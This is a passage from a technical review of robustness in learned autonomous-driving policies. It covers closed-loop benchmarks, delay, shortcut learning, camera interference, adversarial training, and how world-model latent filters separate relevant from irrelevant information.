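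This could explain why Gaussian noise was harmless on the road and pixelation was not, but the published results don't include enough information to check. Averaging the signed steering error over a second or two of driving would distinguish a steady pull from jitter. Researchers could calculate this average from the recordings they already have.

### How a displaced car gets into more trouble

When the car drifts off-centre, the camera's view changes and a working policy should steer it back. If the policy corrects by 0.02 radians for every metre of offset, a steady steering error of 0.01 radians moves the car half a metre to one side, where the correction cancels the error. If the correction is half as strong, the car settles a full metre off its path, which may be enough for a collision on a street with parked cars.

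The strength of this correction is hard to measure on ordinary recordings because a human driver keeps the car near the right path, so few images show the view from elsewhere. A perturbation could barely change the steering on these images and still weaken the network's ability to return to the path from half a metre away.

Training data also often lack views from a car that has drifted off its path, so a policy's errors can compound. Bojarski and colleagues added such off-centre views to their training data. Lambertenghi and colleagues added mirrored images but mention no off-centre views, so their network may have been trained on few examples of returning to its path.

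The locations of the failures fit this account. Many occurred around the bends in the middle of the route, where the car turned too much or too little. In some milder cases of understeer, the car began to recover after the bend but still drifted into the parked cars. The same steering error might have had no consequences on an empty stretch of road.

Larger and more recent policies have the same weakness. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a policy that uses a vision-language model and was trained mainly on expert driving. In closed-loop simulation, it sometimes changed lanes too early or too aggressively, then failed to recover from its unexpected position among the other cars. The paper attributes this to too few examples of imperfect driving in the training data.

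One way to supply such examples is to disturb the expert on purpose. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) does this for two standard balancing problems in control research. It adds random disturbances while an expert controller holds the system steady, and the network learns from the expert's corrections.

### Recorded error and closed-loop scores in simulation

Simulation makes it possible to compare many policies in closed loop. *Bench2Drive*, a benchmark built on CARLA, has 220 test routes that cover 44 kinds of traffic situation, such as another car cutting in, in various places and weather conditions. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), which introduces a planner called BridgeAD, lists results on this benchmark for several policies, without added perturbations:

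| Policy | Path error on recorded data (m) | Driving score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.71 | 50.1 | 22.7 |
| UniAD | 0.73 | 45.8 | 16.4 |
| VAD | 0.91 | 42.4 | 15.0 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 62.4 | 31.2 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 64.2 | 33.1 |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 59.9 | 30.0 |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 | 18.1 | 0.0 |

AD-MLP had by far the largest path error and the lowest driving score, so a very large error again predicted poor driving. Among the other models, path error was a poor predictor of driving score. TCP-traj had more than twice UniAD's error but scored 14 points higher. TCP-traj, ThinkTwice and DriveAdapter also learned from the internal features of an expert driving program, which may have improved their closed-loop driving without bringing their paths closer to the recorded ones. A path can differ from the recording and still be safe, for instance if the car brakes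 a little earlier than the recorded driver did.

Even on recorded data, path error can stay almost the same while collisions increase. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested six planners on corrupted nuScenes images. Synthetic snow at level 5 raised the path error of one planner, CoIRL-AD, only from 0.63 to 0.64 metres, but the share of its planned paths that hit something rose from 0.18% to 0.53%.

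Closed-loop benchmarks also have measurement problems. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the comfort score Bench2Drive reports alongside its driving score mostly measured how long the car stood still. Across eight policies, the comfort score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97, and a corrected version based on distance reduced this to 0.06. Under the original measure, a policy that stopped in fog and never moved again would have received a high comfort score.

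### Delay, position errors and missing cameras

Slow computation does not affect the results of tests on recorded images, or of many closed-loop tests. The CARLA Leaderboard runs in synchronous mode, in which the simulation waits for the policy's next command, according to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026). The paper proposes a more realistic test in which the simulated car keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake settings until the new command would have been ready.

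At 20 km/h, a real car with a delay of 100 milliseconds moves 0.56 metres before it responds to an image. With a one-second delay, it moves 5.6 metres. The correction for a sideways drift also comes late, when the car may already need a different one, so a long delay can make the car weave.

A network's computing time understates the full delay from camera image to finished plan. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared six driving models for use on a particular vehicle, with a limit of 1.2 seconds on that delay. DriveVA, the model with the best benchmark score, met the limit on computing time alone but missed it once the time to deliver the images to the network and send out the plan was included.

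General-purpose models are slower still. In *DrivingBench* (2026), vision-language models drove a real Toyota Corolla by issuing motion commands, and the car kept moving while they computed the next one. The fastest model, Astra, typically took 4.9 seconds to issue a command. The car travelled about 4 metres between the last image the model received and the moment its command took effect.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured in *SWIFT* how well a planner performs with only old images. Their planner normally combines a slowly updated summary of the scene with the current camera images. They removed the current images and varied the age of the summary, but still gave the planner up-to-date information about the car's own motion. The test, NAVSIM, simulates each planned path for a few seconds and scores it out of 100 for safety, comfort and progress. The planner scored 90.8 with an up-to-date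 summary, 89.0 when the summary was one second old and 83.8 when it was two seconds old. With current images restored, it still scored 89.4 with a two-second-old summary.

These losses are fairly small for such long delays, but NAVSIM scores each plan separately, and the other vehicles don't react to the plan. A late plan therefore can't put the car in a worse position for the next plan, as it could in continuous driving.

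The car's estimate of its position and heading can also be wrong. Planners that combine several frames use this estimate to align them, and a heading error of 2 degrees misplaces a point 20 metres ahead by 70 centimetres. Fang and colleagues combined such a heading error with a position error of 1 metre and motion blur. UniAD's path error rose from 0.94 to 1.68 metres and its collision rate from 0.29% to 1.30%. CoIRL-AD was almost unaffected, with a path error of 0.63 metres in both conditions. Because the three disturbances were always applied together, the results don't show how much of UniAD's decline came from the blur. Fang and colleagues also describe a closed-loop drive in Bench2Drive in which UniAD, with corrupted inputs, sideswiped a car that was cutting in, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen.

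*Bridging Past and Future* tests missing cameras by replacing their images with black ones, which RobustE2E and RoboDriveBench don't do. With black images, BridgeAD's path error on nuScenes rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%, so this planner does depend on its cameras. With only the front camera working, the path error rose only to 0.68 metres, but the collision rate more than doubled, to 0.22%. The front camera is enough to follow most of the recorded paths, but it can't capture a car approaching from the side or from behind.

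## Do driving policies react to things that should not matter?

Driving policies do react to some things that should not matter, such as traffic cones beside the road, even when the image is clear. In the most direct test so far, harmless objects reduced the scores of four leading policies by 4% on average, while situations that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road, reduced them by 54%.

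### How a policy learns the wrong cue

Imitation learning gives a policy examples of what the expert did, but not why. If two things always occur together in the training data, the policy can base its action on either and match the expert equally well. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. Causal confusion, a closely related term, means treating something that accompanies or results from an action as its cause.

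Suppose that every group of traffic cones in the training data marks a construction site in the car's lane, and that the expert always changes lane to pass it. "Change lane if the lane is blocked" and "change lane if there are cones" then fit the data equally well. They differ only in situations that the data lack:

| Situation | In the training data? | Correct action | Action under the cone rule |
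|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, lane blocked | Yes | Change lane | Change lane |
| No cones, lane clear | Yes | Stay in lane | Stay in lane |
| Cones in the next lane, own lane clear | No | Stay in lane | Change lane |
| Lane blocked by something else, no cones | No | Change lane | Stay in lane and hit the obstacle |

The same shortcut causes an unnecessary lane change in one case and a collision in another, but only the lane change is a reaction to irrelevant input.

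Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (*PlanT 2.0*, 2025) found this shortcut in their planner of the same name, built for the CARLA simulator. Instead of camera images, PlanT 2.0 receives privileged information from the simulator: the type, position, size and speed of nearby objects, and a simple map of the road. Researchers can therefore move one object and leave everything else unchanged. The planner learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that also uses the simulator's exact data.

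When the researchers moved a construction site to the opposite lane, or to the right of the car's lane, PlanT 2.0 still planned a path around it as if it were straight ahead. When they left the large warning sign in the lane but removed the cones behind it, the planner did not react to the sign.

PlanT 2.0 also learned a shortcut from the car's own heading. The expert driver in its training data, PDM-Lite, starts to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so the road in that data is clear whenever the car has begun to turn out. When the researchers turned the car by hand to about 10 to 15 degrees while traffic was approaching, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The expert turned because the road was clear, but the planner used the turn as evidence that the road was clear, which is a case of causal confusion.

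Giving a policy the car's current speed can cause a similar problem. Speed changes little from one moment to the next, so a policy can match the expert most of the time by keeping its speed the same, and a stationary car may then never start. Gerstenecker and colleagues left current speed out of PlanT 2.0's input because adding it made the driving worse in early tests. But without it, PlanT 2.0 apparently inferred the speed from the speed limit, and planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian when the limit was higher.

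### Testing the same road with one change

Standard benchmarks often miss such shortcuts because they reuse the training scenarios. PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive with its map of the road and 93.3 without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The model could evidently handle most of the test without information about where the lanes were.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a closed-loop benchmark of 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with an average route length of 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One is a standard CARLA route, and the other has one deliberate change from 17 new classes of scenario, such as an animal crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The pairing separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the road, which Mallak and Maalouf could not do with recordings of different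 streets.

The benchmark's designers ran seven learned policies three times each. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which is low if either is low.

| Policy | Input | Success, standard routes (%) | Success, changed routes (%) | Relative drop (%) | Combined score, standard → changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
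| TCP | Camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| UniAD | Cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 | 41.2 → 33.9 |
| Orion | Cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 52.5 → 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 | 72.4 → 61.5 |
| SimLingo | Camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 | 80.9 → 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 | 80.8 → 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object data | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 | 86.4 → 64.8 |

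Success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. Orion had the smallest relative drop but failed on more than half of the changed routes. A version of PDM-Lite that the designers extended to cover the new scenarios succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

Newer policies do better but still succeed less often on changed routes than on standard ones. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists success rates for BevAD, a camera-only policy, of 83.3% on standard routes and 68.7% on changed ones, a relative drop of 17.5%.

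### Harmless objects and unfamiliar situations

Five of the 17 classes add something that a driver should ignore. They are a construction site to the right of the car's path, one in the opposite lane, small objects that the car can pass without leaving its lane, a crowd standing on the pavement, and a picture of a child or a red light on an advertisement or bus stop.

The other classes require the car to respond. In some, it must slow down or stop for a hazard that looks unfamiliar, such as an animal or a car that brakes without brake lights. In others, it must steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or do something that is rare or absent in the training data, such as following people walking in its lane. The table gives the combined score on the changed routes and, in brackets, the change from the matching standard routes.

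| Policy | Harmless objects | Slowing or stopping | Steering around obstacles | Unfamiliar behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 42.8 (+3.6%) | 31.4 (−10.3%) | 6.2 (−1.4%) | 22.1 (−30.6%) |
| UniAD | 66.3 (−4.7%) | 26.3 (+4.6%) | 13.0 (+84.2%) | 17.9 (−67.9%) |
| Orion | 66.0 (−8.4%) | 53.0 (−9.6%) | 34.0 (+47.9%) | 35.4 (−34.0%) |
| HiP-AD | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 42.6 (−46.6%) |
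| SimLingo | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) |
| TransFuser++ | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) |
| PlanT 2.0 | 82.9 (−13.7%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

Gerstenecker and colleagues focus on the four policies that drove reliably on standard routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The policies' scores fell by an average of 4.4% with harmless objects, 7.2% when they had to slow or stop, 33.6% when they had to steer around something and 53.6% when they needed unfamiliar behaviour. The 84% rise in UniAD's score in the steering category means little because it scored only about 7 on the standard routes.

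TCP and HiP-AD scored about 4% higher with harmless objects in the scene. Objects such as a crowd on the pavement should not improve driving, so changes of this size are probably due to chance. The losses of TransFuser++ and UniAD are at most slightly larger. PlanT 2.0's loss of 13.7% is harder to attribute to chance.

The scores may understate how much the policies reacted, because an unnecessary reaction often has no consequences. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% more slowly on the routes with harmless objects, while the other policies kept their speed. When SimLingo passed a construction site beside its path, it slowed and prepared to change lane, but usually carried on. PlanT 2.0 swerved as if the site were in its way, and did the same for a single mailbox on the centre line. On a busy road, either reaction could cause a crash.

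Reactions to harmless objects, which a latent filter is meant to prevent, caused the smallest average loss of the four categories. Removing irrelevant features from the latent state can't teach a policy to wait at a blocked road.

### The wall with a road painted on it

Small changes to familiar obstacles showed which cues the policies used. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site cut TransFuser++'s combined score from 33.2 to 0 and SimLingo's from 75.7 to 56.1. Removing the cones but leaving the sign cut PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. None of the four policies scored above 23 with obstacles made from other CARLA objects, even though the obstacles were large and clearly visible in both camera and lidar data.

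Policies also failed when obstacles blocked the whole road. In one scenario, the obstacles are trucks, vans or hay bales, and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds until they disappear. In the training data, the car could get past every obstacle. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle in front of it but still planned to drive at full speed.

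The most extreme scenario puts a large wall across the road. In four of its five versions, the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. All four policies fell from a combined score of about 100 to 0, meaning no run succeeded. SimLingo adjusted its path to the pictured road and identified a vehicle in the picture.

However, the picture doesn't explain all of these failures. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, and TransFuser++ has a lidar, which would have measured a solid surface. The policies also failed at the fifth wall, which is plain brick. SimLingo did react to a plain wall, but tried to change lanes and crashed.

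The wall changes the correct action from driving to stopping, so it is not a perturbation. Only the picture on it is misleading. Measuring the picture's effect would require a policy that reliably stops at a plain wall.

### Exact object data did not solve the problem

PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 25.0%, the largest drop of the seven policies. It had the highest score on standard routes, but on changed routes it scored below TransFuser++, which uses camera and lidar data. PlanT 2.0's input contains no shadows, glare, textures or pictures on billboards, so removing image clutter was not enough for it to generalise.

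Most of this loss came from unfamiliar situations rather than irrelevant input. PlanT 2.0 failed to stop at blocked roads, avoid construction sites without cones, or drive around unfamiliar obstacles. It also had more collisions when an ordinary car took its right of way, because in training only emergency vehicles had done that. Its swerves around the mailbox and the construction site beside its path were reactions to irrelevant input, since neither object required a response.

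The simplified input may have made these swerves more likely. The static objects in PlanT 2.0's training data came only from construction sites, and the planner receives them as boxes, without images. A mailbox near the lane is therefore represented by much the same small box as a traffic cone, although the two look very different in a camera image.

The input also left out fences, and on some rural roads PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit them while making room for oncoming vehicles. A latent filter could make the same mistake by discarding a fence that the car needs to avoid. It could also keep the cones, which are often relevant, and so preserve the shortcut.

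The comparison with TransFuser++ doesn't prove that object data made the planner less robust, because the two policies also differ in design and training. A fair test would be to train the same planner on the same drives, once with images and once with object data.

### Adding components around the policy

Two recent systems improve results on Fail2Drive without retraining the policy. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger set of results. Its system adds three components to a driving policy: a perception module, a safety filter that checks the commands (unrelated to a latent filter), and programmed skills such as passing an obstacle or joining traffic. A small vision-language model proposes which task the car should perform. A skill can control the speed while the policy continues to steer.

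The final system raised SimLingo's success rate on the changed routes from 55% to 89%. AutoMoT, a newer policy, improved from 55% to 87%, and BridgeDrive from 75% to 94%. Relative to standard routes, success rates on changed routes were 21% to 31% lower without the system and 4% to 6% lower with it.

These figures are somewhat inflated because AI coding agents had used 68 of the 200 routes to revise and check the skills. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training or fine-tuning on its scenarios. Huang and colleagues did not retrain any network, but rewriting code after failures on the test routes can have a similar effect to training on them.

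An earlier version of the system, which the team froze before revising it on Fail2Drive, provides a cleaner test. It raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82% and SimLingo's from 67% to 80%, averaged over standard and changed routes. The final version raised AutoMoT's success rate from 69% to 95% on the 132 routes outside the development set, though some of those routes may belong to the same scenario classes as the 68 development routes.

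SimLingo normally uses only a camera, so the lidar data that came with the added perception module could explain part of its gain. But AutoMoT already used the same kind of perception, and its average success rate also rose by 25 percentage points.

*AutoAgent0* uses a separate program to check each planned path against rules and detected objects before the car follows it. If no path passes, a language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking or reversing, which the program also checks. Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in a collision. On some other routes, the car stopped instead of colliding because the system found no acceptable way to continue.

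In both systems, the policy keeps its shortcuts, but other components can override it before they cause a crash.

### Deliberate perturbations

*AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of camera attack in CARLA: blur, coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that make object detectors report "ghost" objects. The two policies tested, Transfuser (the predecessor of TransFuser++) and Interfuser, also use lidar, which kept working.

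The table gives driving scores out of 100 under CARLA's older rule, which multiplies penalties.

| Interference | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur in every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| Electromagnetic interference, nine settings | 0.3 to 100 | 12.6 to 100 |
| Ghost objects, six settings | 1.1 to 60 | 35 to 70 |

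Both policies drove very badly under constant blur and steadily better as the blur became less frequent. Transfuser had 11 collisions under constant blur, so its intact lidar did not compensate for the degraded images.

The other results are irregular. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser got stuck almost immediately when every frame was affected, scored 100 when every fourth frame was affected, and scored 21.6 when only every eleventh was. Interfuser scored 100 in three of the nine settings, higher than its score with clean images. The test used only one route of 1.13 kilometres, and a single collision with a vehicle reduces the score from 100 to 60. These results show that interference can cause accidents, but not which strength or frequency is the most dangerous.

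Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller losses to its safety controller, a final stage that restricts the driving commands. The controller also made the car so cautious that, on clean images, it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It helped little under constant blur, where Interfuser completed only 9% of the route, compared with 65% for Transfuser.

The same study proposes a detector that compares overlapping camera views and consecutive frames. It classified all 4,450 test examples correctly as normal or as one of the three kinds of interference. The researchers had trained it on examples of the same three kinds, so the perfect result is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind. Two methods that look for anything unlike normal images detected all the blur but none of the ghost objects. The detector only warns of interference, and the researchers leave switching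 to a safe backup controller for future work.

### Worst-case and average robustness

Random perturbations measure average robustness, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Let L(x + δ) be the policy's error when a change δ is added to the image x, and let ε be the largest change allowed:

average error = mean of L(x + δ) over randomly chosen δ

worst-case error = maximum of L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

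Suppose policy A has a path error of 0.2 metres under 99 of 100 possible changes and 5 metres under the last one, while policy B has an error of 0.5 metres under all 100. Policy A has the better average, about 0.25 metres against 0.5, but its worst case is ten times as bad. Random tests will usually favour A, but an attacker who finds its worst case can cause a much larger error than is possible with B.

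Adversarial training aims to reduce a network's worst-case error by searching for small input changes that increase its error, then training it to perform well despite them. In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to planners with several internal stages, such as tracking, mapping and planning. They added disturbances to the input of every stage, chosen to increase the total error across stages. They also adjusted how much each stage counted during training so that none dominated.

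The method made both tested planners less accurate on clean images. The table gives the average path error in metres on nuScenes, tested with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks.

| Planner | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.08 | 1.28 | 2.55 | 1.78 |
| VAD | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

Adversarial training raised UniAD's error by 0.20 metres on clean images and lowered it by 0.77 metres under attack. Its average error would therefore fall only if more than about 21% of its images were attacked. For VAD, the threshold is 76%. Adversarial training would make these planners less accurate in everyday driving, but it can still be worthwhile if it prevents a rare but serious crash. It also reduced the error under six natural corruptions by an average of 0.15 metres.

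In the VAD results, the planner's error after training was 0.89 metres under one attack, lower than its 1.08 metres on clean images. An attacker could always leave the image unchanged, so the true worst case can't be better than the clean result. The attack evidently didn't find the changes that most harm the planned path. A planner can look robust because the attack was weak, and so can a latent filter if the attacker's search doesn't account for it.

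Zhang and colleagues tested the planners in closed loop in CARLA with a fixed disturbance. UniAD's driving score fell only slightly, from 39.4 on clean images to 37.9 under attack, so there was little loss for the training to reverse. After the training, it scored 38.9 under attack. VAD's score fell from 37.7 to 25.6 under attack. After the training, its score under attack was 35.4 in the paper's table but 26.9 in the text, so it is unclear whether VAD recovered most of its loss or almost none.

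## How is a latent filter supposed to work, and when can it fail?

A latent filter is supposed to pass on the parts of the latent state that matter for driving and discard the rest. In theory, this works when the clutter varied during training and doesn't affect the relevant parts of the image. A filter can fail if the clutter is new, if it covers the lane markings, or if something that didn't matter in training, such as rain, later changes how the car should drive.

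### Why a world model stores the clouds

Many world models learn by reconstruction. The network compresses each camera image into a latent state and redraws the image from it, and training reduces the difference between the two images. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, describe the training of Dreamer, a widely used world model, as maximising a sum of three terms:

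ln q(x | z) + ln q(r | z) − β · KL

Here x is the image, z the latent state and r the reward. The first two terms are high when the latent state makes the true image and the true reward likely. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the distribution over latent states inferred from the new image with the one the model predicted before the image arrived.

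The first term weights every pixel equally, whether or not it matters for driving. Suppose a cloud covers 3,000 pixels and the brake lights of the car ahead cover 10, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing the cloud too bright by 0.1 gives a squared error of 3,000 × 0.1² = 30. Leaving out the brake lights gives an error of only 10 × 1² = 10. A network with limited room in its latent state will therefore store the cloud first.

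Fu and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated running robot. They trained Dreamer in three sizes, and with a plain background, size made little difference. With a complex background, all three did much worse, but the larger models outperformed the smaller ones. The robot needed the same information to run in both cases, so the background must have been taking up the extra capacity.

### What an ideal filter would return

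The standard way to define "relevant" comes from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Their exogenous block Markov decision process divides the state into two parts:

z = (s, ξ)

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

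r = R(s, a)

The prime marks the next time step, and a is the action. The relevant part, s, responds to actions and determines the reward. The irrelevant part, ξ, changes over time independently of s and the actions, and it affects neither s nor the reward. In the paper's example, someone walks beside a pond. The walker's position is s, and the ducks, the ripples and the changing light are ξ.

The word "block" refers to a further assumption, that two different states can never produce the same image. Each image then identifies its state, so there is an ideal encoder φ* that maps each image to s alone. This could greatly reduce the training data needed. With 100 relevant states and 1,000 backgrounds, there are 100,000 cases for a network that treats every combination as new, but the ideal encoder reduces them to 100.

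Researchers still use this model, for example to study learning from video in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026). In its strict form, the model requires every image to identify all of ξ, including buildings out of view. Buildings belong to ξ because they don't react to the car, but the car's turn at a junction determines whether the camera records them. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) relaxes the model by dropping this requirement for ξ.

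Being relevant is not the same as being controllable. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, sort information by both properties. Applied to driving, their scheme looks like this:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the car's actions | The car's position in its lane | The car's shadow on the road |
| Does not respond to the car's actions | The colour of a traffic light | The shape of a cloud |

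Wang and colleagues show that a policy can safely ignore uncontrollable information if that information only adds a separate amount to the reward. For example, if the reward included a bonus for sunny weather, the policy could ignore the weather because the car would receive the bonus whatever it did. A traffic light's colour belongs in s, even though the car can't change it, because it determines whether the car is penalised for crossing the line.

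In a city, a filter that selects by controllability alone could discard information that a driving policy needs, such as traffic lights and much of the movement of other cars. *CF-JEPA* (2026), for example, learns without rewards, separates what the actions influence from what evolves by itself, and uses only the controllable part for control. Pan, Zhu and colleagues name driving as a case with many uncontrollable changes, and the world model in their method, Iso-Dream, represents these changes on a separate branch.

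### Predicting a map of the scene

In practice nobody has the ideal encoder, so researchers train filters with indirect signals. The most explicit is a map. Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, introduced SEM2, whose filter must yield a bird's-eye map of the road, the route and the vehicles, as well as the reward. The map part of the loss is

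map loss = −ln p(m | f(z))

where f(z) is the filtered state and m the true map, which the simulator supplies. A decoder network turns f(z) into a probability for each possible map. If each cell of the map is either occupied or free, a cell adds 0.11 to the loss when the decoder gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives it 0.1.

Clouds aren't on the map, so the decoder doesn't need them, but the map loss is the same whether f(z) contains only the road or also the clouds, as long as the decoder ignores the clouds. SEM2's loss has no term that penalizes superfluous information. A small filtered state would leave less room for clouds, but that limit would come from the network's design, not the loss.

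The map also fixes in advance what counts as relevant. If it shows other cars as plain boxes, it doesn't train the filter to pass on information about their brake lights.

### Predicting the reward and the next latent state

A second signal needs no map. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, write it as two losses for an encoder φ:

reward loss = (R(φ(x), a) − r)²

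next-state loss = −ln P(φ(x′) | φ(x), a)

One small network, R, predicts the reward from the encoded image and the action. Another, P, predicts the encoding of the next image. Training adjusts the encoder so that both predictions improve.

The reward loss alone doesn't capture all the information needed to choose an action. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid that earns a reward for moving forward. The position of its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next movement may require its whole pose. Similarly, a car on an open road and a car two seconds away from a stopped truck can earn the same reward at that moment.

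The next-state loss fills this gap by working backwards. The latent state at the moment of the crash must indicate a crash, because the reward drops. The state before it must encode the truck, because otherwise P couldn't predict the crash. The same applies to each earlier state.

An encoder could minimise the next-state loss by returning the same vector for every image, because the next vector would then be perfectly predictable. The reward loss rules this out if the rewards vary. But training doesn't have to end in this collapse even without the reward loss. When Luo and colleagues trained an encoder with the next-state loss alone, it still filtered out noise, and adding the reward loss improved the filtering only a little.

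Training an encoder to predict the reward and the next latent state does not reliably remove clutter that is easy to predict. Random flicker makes the next latent state harder to predict, so training tends to remove it. A cloud drifting steadily across the sky may remain, because an encoder that keeps the cloud's position can still predict both the reward and the next state.

### Bisimulation distance

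The third signal compares pairs of images. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same rewards now and in the future, whatever actions follow. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance:

d(x₁, x₂) = max over a of [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ · W(x₁′, x₂′) ]

The first part is the difference in immediate reward. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of possible next images, which is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, over all ways of pairing images from one set with images from the other. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later differences less weight.

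Suppose γ is 0.9 and a car earns a reward of 1 per step. In one image a stopped truck is two steps ahead, and in the other the road is clear. If the car holds its speed, the rewards are equal in this step and the next. In the following step, the car in the first case crashes and receives −10, while the car in the second receives 1, and both drives end. The distance is at least 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 11 = 8.9. If the two images differ only in their clouds, every term is zero, and so is the distance.

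Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training loss. They draw two images from past driving, encode them and compare the distance between the encodings with an estimate of the bisimulation distance:

loss = ( ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ · W(P(φ(x₁), a₁), P(φ(x₂), a₂)) )²

The encoder thus learns to place images close together if they lead to similar rewards, even if they look very different.

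Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric removes all irrelevant noise in an exogenous block process. The proof starts with every distance at zero and applies the metric's definition repeatedly. Two images with the same s have equal immediate rewards for any given action, because rewards depend only on s and the action. Their possible next images can be paired so that the two images in each pair also share an s, which means their distance is still zero. The distance between the original images therefore stays at zero at every step.

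The guarantee doesn't carry over to the learned metric, which compares images only under the current policy's actions instead of under every action. Suppose two manoeuvres are equally good overall, but one brings more of its reward immediately. A policy that chooses one under clouds and the other in sunshine is still optimal. But the immediate rewards differ between the cloudy and the sunny image, so the distance between the two images is above zero and the encoder learns to keep the clouds. The learned metric is sure to remove the noise only if the policy already ignores it. The stored rewards also come from older policies, and the predictions of the next state contain errors.

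Rare rewards cause another problem. Efroni and colleagues point out that if the reward is the same everywhere, all distances are zero and the encoder merges all states into one. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) examines this collapse and the opposite problem, in which the encodings grow without limit. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) prevents the collapse by comparing predicted rewards instead of actual ones. But where the actual rewards are all equal, the predictions can differ only because of their errors, which may be unrelated to what is relevant to the task.

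### Splitting the latent state

The fourth signal gives the clutter a place of its own. Fu and colleagues train two world models side by side, one for the relevant part of the latent state, s⁺, and one for the irrelevant part, s⁻. Training maximises four terms:

| Term | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ln q(x \| s⁺, s⁻) | The two parts together must redraw the image |
| ln q(r \| s⁺) | The relevant part must predict the reward |
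| −λ₁ · max ln q(r \| s⁻) | The irrelevant part must not predict the reward |
| λ₂ · ln q(x \| s⁻) | The irrelevant part must redraw as much of the image as it can by itself |

For the third term, an extra network learns to predict the reward from s⁻, while training changes s⁻ to make that network fail. The last term is necessary because without it s⁻ could stay empty, and the whole image would be reconstructed from s⁺. The policy receives only s⁺.

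This method can encode clutter in the wrong part of the latent state. Suppose trees in the training data line only the fast roads, where the car earns more reward. The trees then predict the reward, so the third term pushes them out of s⁻. The model must still reconstruct them, so it has to encode them in s⁺.

Fu and colleagues combine the two redrawn images with a mask that determines how much of each pixel comes from each part. Wang and colleagues object that this can't separate effects such as a shaking camera, which moves the relevant objects and the background together. Their own method has no mask. Instead, it makes information more expensive in the relevant part, x̂, than in two other parts, ŷ and ẑ:

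loss = reconstruction loss + α · (KL(x̂) + β · KL(ŷ) + β · KL(ẑ)), with β below 1

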